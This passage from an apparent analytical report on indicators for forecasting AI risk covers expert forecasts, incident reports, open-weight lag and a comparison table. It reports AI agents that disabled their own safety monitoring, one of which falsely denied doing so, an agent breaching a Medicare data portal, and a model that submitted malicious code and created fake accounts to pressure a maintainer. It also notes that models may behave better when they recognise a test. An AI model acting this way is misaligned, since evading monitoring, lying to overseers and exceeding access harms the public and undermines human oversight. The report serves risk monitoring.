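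Forecasters had considered a large acceleration unlikely. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. A qualifying period has to begin by January 2027. METR's estimate covers only one company and uses a different baseline, so it doesn't settle the question.

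Participants in the pilot also said which test results would change their estimates. If AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters would have raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts would have stayed at about 20%. High scores on day-long tasks would not have changed either group's estimate much, because both groups expected them. By November 2026, models could finish week-long tasks with checkable answers but still did poorly on METR's judgment tasks, yet the pace of progress at Anthropic had already roughly doubled. Anyone who waited for success on month-long projects would have missed the start of the acceleration.

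### Incident reports

Incident reports come too late to prevent the first case, but they show what AI systems do outside a test. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June case, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). New York's 72-hour reporting rule should shorten such delays for the cases it covers.

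People rarely doubt that a reported incident happened, but they often disagree about what it means. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The number of reports is even harder to interpret, because it rises when agents behave worse, when more people use them, and when a company looks harder for incidents or discloses more of them.

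In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when it replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect recognition of the test rather than better behaviour, which would make a good result less reassuring.

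### How soon an ability spreads

Safeguards on a closed model protect the public only until someone releases an equally capable model with downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards from a copy they control. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) put the best open model about three months behind the best public closed ones in early December. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

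These lags can serve as a forecast. Once a closed model shows a dangerous ability, governments and companies have roughly three to seven months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. The hacking record fits this fairly well. The best closed models scored 82% on Cybench at the end of 2025, so with a lag of six to seven months, downloadable models would match them in June or July 2026. Attacks rose from September. But this is a single case, the lag was estimated from later data, and some of the attackers used closed models.

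The lag is an average over many tests, so an open model could catch up much sooner on one ability and later on another. It is also measured from a closed model's public release, but nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can use the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses. Defenders therefore probably have more than seven months, unless another developer independently builds a model that can find such weaknesses.

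### The indicators compared

| Indicator | Public beforehand? | Lead time so far | False alarms | Saturation and gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test score | Yes | One to three months before developers raised safeguards | Perhaps in 2025, when novices with AI did no better in the laboratory | AI already matches the top experts |
| Laboratory trials with novices | No, results take months | None | Few, but small trials can miss real effects | Hard to game |
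| Developers' risk ratings | Yes | Three to five months | Possible, since both 2025 decisions were precautionary | The developer sets the levels and can drop a category |
| Hacking-test scores | Yes | About nine months before attacks rose, none for cryptography | None clear so far | Near the ceiling, and models can look up answers |
| Time horizon | Yes | Several months while the trend holds | Overstates ability on work that needs judgment | Models outgrew one set of tasks in about three months |
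| Share of research led by AI | Only if the company publishes it | Unknown | Unknown | The company's own models supply the ratings |
| Overall pace of progress | Partly, with most key evidence redacted | Almost none | Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace | Developers can tune models to benchmarks |
| Incident reports | No | None for the first case | Few about the event, more about its cause | Developers choose most of what they disclose |
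| Open-weight lag | Yes | Three to seven months before an ability spreads | Averages can mislead about a single ability | Developers can tune models to benchmarks |
| Training compute | Rarely | None in 2025 | Many harmless models cross the thresholds | Better algorithms erode any fixed threshold |
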